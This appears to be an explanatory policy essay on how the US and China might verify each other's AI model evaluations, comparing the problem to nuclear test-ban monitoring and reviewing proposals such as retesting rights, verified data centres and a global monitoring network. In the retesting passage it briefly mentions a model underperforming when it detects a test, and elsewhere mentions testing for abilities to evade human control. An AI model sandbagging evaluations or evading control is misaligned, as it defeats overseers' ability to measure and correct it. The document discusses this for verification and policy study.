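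Chance also affects the measured gap. If the institutes used 200 tasks and their errors were independent, the real gap between their methods could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. With 2,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between 9 and 15. It would probably narrow further if both institutes used the same tasks, because an unusually hard set would lower both scores.

More tasks would not help if the gap differs from one model to another. Suppose the American institute had switched off the open-weight model's refusals and the Chinese institute had not. If the closed model never refuses, both institutes would score it at 60%, and the adjusted figure would be 12 points too low. If it refuses half the tasks it could otherwise solve, the Chinese institute would get 30%, and the adjusted figure would be 18 points too high. Other causes of the gap could produce similar errors. For example,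 if one institute allows more time, a model that uses the extra time well gains more than one that stops early.

Seismologists needed a separate correction for each nuclear test site, and each closed AI model would likewise need its own. The open-weight models available for calibration are also less capable than the best closed models, so officials would be extending the correction beyond the range in which anyone had checked it.

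The institutes could find out how stable the gap is by testing several open-weight models from different developers. If the ratio of odds always fell between 1.5 and 1.8, the adjusted score would be between 45% and 50%, which is precise enough to be useful. If the ratio ranged from 1 to 4.5, Beijing would learn little, because the adjusted score could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

A dishonest host could still use strong elicitation in the shared exercise and weak elicitation on its own closed model. This is easier than cheating by altering a nuclear test site, because an evaluator can change a prompt in seconds, while a state cannot change the rock under the site between explosions. The two sides would have to agree on the elicitation settings in advance and check that the host used the same ones on its closed model.

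Both countries at least have experience testing the necessary models. Besides the American centre's tests, a think tank close to the Chinese government evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026).

### A model can change after the test

Warheads are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, whereas the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters can fit on a memory stick, and a developer can alter them the day after a test. Dong concludes that verification has to be continuous, because the model covered by a one-off certificate soon falls out of use.

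Weapons were sometimes moved without being declared, as the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe showed, but the Soviet Union could not make a thousand copies of a missile in a few hours, as a developer can with an AI model.

Hashes show whether a file has changed, but not which file a data centre is running. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps for this, which copy the data passing through a data centre's cables. The operator commits to these records before knowing which ones an inspector will examine. The inspector then checks a random sample on computers with no outside connection. The records can link each run of a model to a particular machine and time. If one answer in 100 came from an unlisted model, and the check could recognise such answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

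Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists a closely related claim that such tools might verify, which is that the model running on certain chips has passed certain evaluations. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in finding uses for them, but the claim is close to what a rival would want to know. Neither proposal helps with a copy of the model running on computers outside the monitored buildings.

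A developer could also submit a weaker model and keep a better one for itself. Because of this danger, an article in Lawfare proposes that the United States and China build a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every national one, so that neither country would gain much by hiding a model. But a country that suspected its rival of having a better model than the joint laboratory's would still need a way to verify this.

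### An AI test leaves no outside trace

Unlike a large nuclear explosion, an AI test can take place in a locked room without anyone outside knowing.

Outside detection works better for computing on an industrial scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one study that found facilities with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could be detected. The study did not establish how small a facility would have to be to escape notice, and the paper contains little about hosts that actively hide their sites. An evaluation needs far less computing power. Many large models run on a single server with eight H100s, which uses about ten kilowatts, and a data centre might contain thousands of identical servers doing ordinary work.

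Monitors of small nuclear explosions, such as the one alleged at Lop Nur, depend on the host's cooperation or on secret intelligence, as monitors of AI tests do. Defectors can reveal what instruments miss, as Vladimir Pasechnik did about the Soviet biological weapons program.

A more practical reply is that an AI test is easy to repeat. Suppose a developer finds that its model breaks into a test network in six out of ten attempts, and deletes the result. If the monitor has the right to order ten more attempts with the same weights, the model will probably break in again, because at a 60% success rate the chance of ten straight failures is about one in 10,000. The monitor would not need to discover the deleted result, so a right to retest would reduce the harm from omissions with less effort than any search for hidden tests.

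This works only if the host submits the same weights, the evaluators use equally strong elicitation, and the model does not underperform when it detects the test. It also gives the monitor no information about a model whose existence the host has hidden.

### Some test methods are dangerous to share

The two sides in the 1988 experiment could exchange facts about rock without teaching each other to build better bombs. Sharing the methods of an AI test carries more risk, because a prompt that reveals a dangerous ability can also help a rival use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Evaluators used the phrase to bring out better performance, and developers later built it into some models' standing instructions.

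Even the test questions are sensitive. A developer who wants a model that can help make a weapon can use a precise test of that ability to measure progress. Questions about cyberattacks may also show which weaknesses in a country's networks most worry its government.

Bucknall and colleagues mention a more encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. However, unlike a better lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, better elicitation makes a model more useful to an attacker.

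Other writers want more openness. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), shared approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control, are among the most valuable things US-China talks could produce. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites Cold War exchanges of missile data to argue for sharing the best ways to test whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. Bucknall and colleagues consider these subjects among the riskiest.

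Much of this disagreement is about how much detail to share. A testing instruction such as "run each task ten times and count refusals separately" reveals very little, but a list of virology questions with the prompts that got the best answers could reveal a great deal. Governments could share the first kind of information and withhold the second.

But that compromise weakens the calibration in the previous example. The gap between two institutes may come from the very prompts they will not share, and a comparison on harmless tasks would not necessarily apply to dangerous ones. The institutes might differ by two points on general knowledge and by 25 on hacking. Daley's warning applies well here, because protecting the test methods makes the scores harder to interpret.

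Another Lawfare article suggests addressing this problem with cryptography that proves a result without revealing the data behind it. This would protect the weights, but both sides would still have to agree on the test program, and a good one contains the elicitation methods they want to hide. A secure enclave could hide some of the prompts too, but the host would then be running instructions it could not read.

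### Twenty years of preparation

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades before its ideas entered the test-ban treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Twenty years would cover 10 to 40 such cycles, so a method designed in the first cycle would probably be useless by the end of that period.

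Daley still considers the group a useful precedent, because scientists from rival states built a common technical basis before their governments agreed on a ban. For AI, Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing, after which scientists would revise the methods. The work might start with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The rounds should measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

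The nuclear work was slow for both political and physical reasons. Seismologists had to install instruments around the world and wait for earthquakes and explosions. The 1988 experiment, which had a narrower purpose and support from both leaders, took nine months from the summit agreement to the second explosion. AI evaluators can download a model and compare results within weeks. But governments may not decide any faster what to share, so the technical work could easily be ready years before anyone has permission to use it.

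That is a reason to start early and to have the same experts meet regularly, since a new team would have to repeat the old team's mistakes. Governments may find it hard to keep these experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Proposals for joint experiments

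Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might work together. They judged that writing common procedures and researching verification methods would be easier than sharing computing facilities or running joint evaluations. A verification method mostly confirms an existing claim, so it is less likely to make anyone's models more capable. Common procedures can record what both sides already know.

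A state could hide a flaw in a jointly designed verification tool and later exploit the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. States could also push for procedures that favour their own companies.

Joint evaluations are harder because visitors may need special access to the model and test equipment, and could tamper with either. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against joint evaluations, and see little risk in jointly writing a benchmark on a less sensitive subject, such as false or biased answers. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so their ranking reflects Western worries more than what Beijing would accept. The ranking's overlap with the later US-Chinese paper, which shares two of these authors, suggests that at least some Chinese scholars also want to begin with verification research.

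Several proposals would give governments a place to start. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment prefers a "parallel" approach, in which each side would describe its evaluations and precautions without making them conditional on what the other does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts his idea. This approach avoids a long negotiation, but each side could show only its most flattering results.

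*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, describes a more ambitious plan that includes a data centre both sides have verified, which can run calculations without revealing private data. Both sides could inspect the machines beforehand, which might ease Beijing's suspicion of American processors. The host would still have to bring its model weights to a place where its rival had handled the equipment.

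### A Global AI Monitoring Network

Andersson Sundén and colleagues began their 2026 proposal, published through Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, with a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Such organisations also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

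From this they derive a design for a future AI treaty with many members. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked unusual. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another, whereas under the CTBT a government would have to request the inspection.

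The historical figures are weaker support than they look because they show what states agreed to, which may reflect what was politically possible more than what worked. For an exchange between only the United States and China, they also support direct inspection by the two states over a new organisation.

Automatic triggers would also need careful adjustment. If the network monitored 200 sites and wrongly flagged each one in 1% of normal weeks, it would cause about 104 needless inspections a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list how to set these triggers among the problems still to solve.

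The greater difficulty is that the network would not measure test results. A seismic station records the explosion that the CTBT bans. Electricity data can suggest that a company is training a large model, but it can't show what the model can do or whether it failed a test. The table compares what a rival could learn from each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | What a rival would learn | What would remain unknown |
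|---|---|---|
| Joint research on verification | Whether a tool works as its designers intended | Any particular model's abilities |
| Joint test of an open-weight model | How far the two institutes' methods differ | How the host tests its closed models |
| Mutually verified data centre | The score of the weights that the host submits | Whether the host uses other weights elsewhere |
| Global AI Monitoring Network | Where large-scale computing is probably taking place | What any evaluation found |
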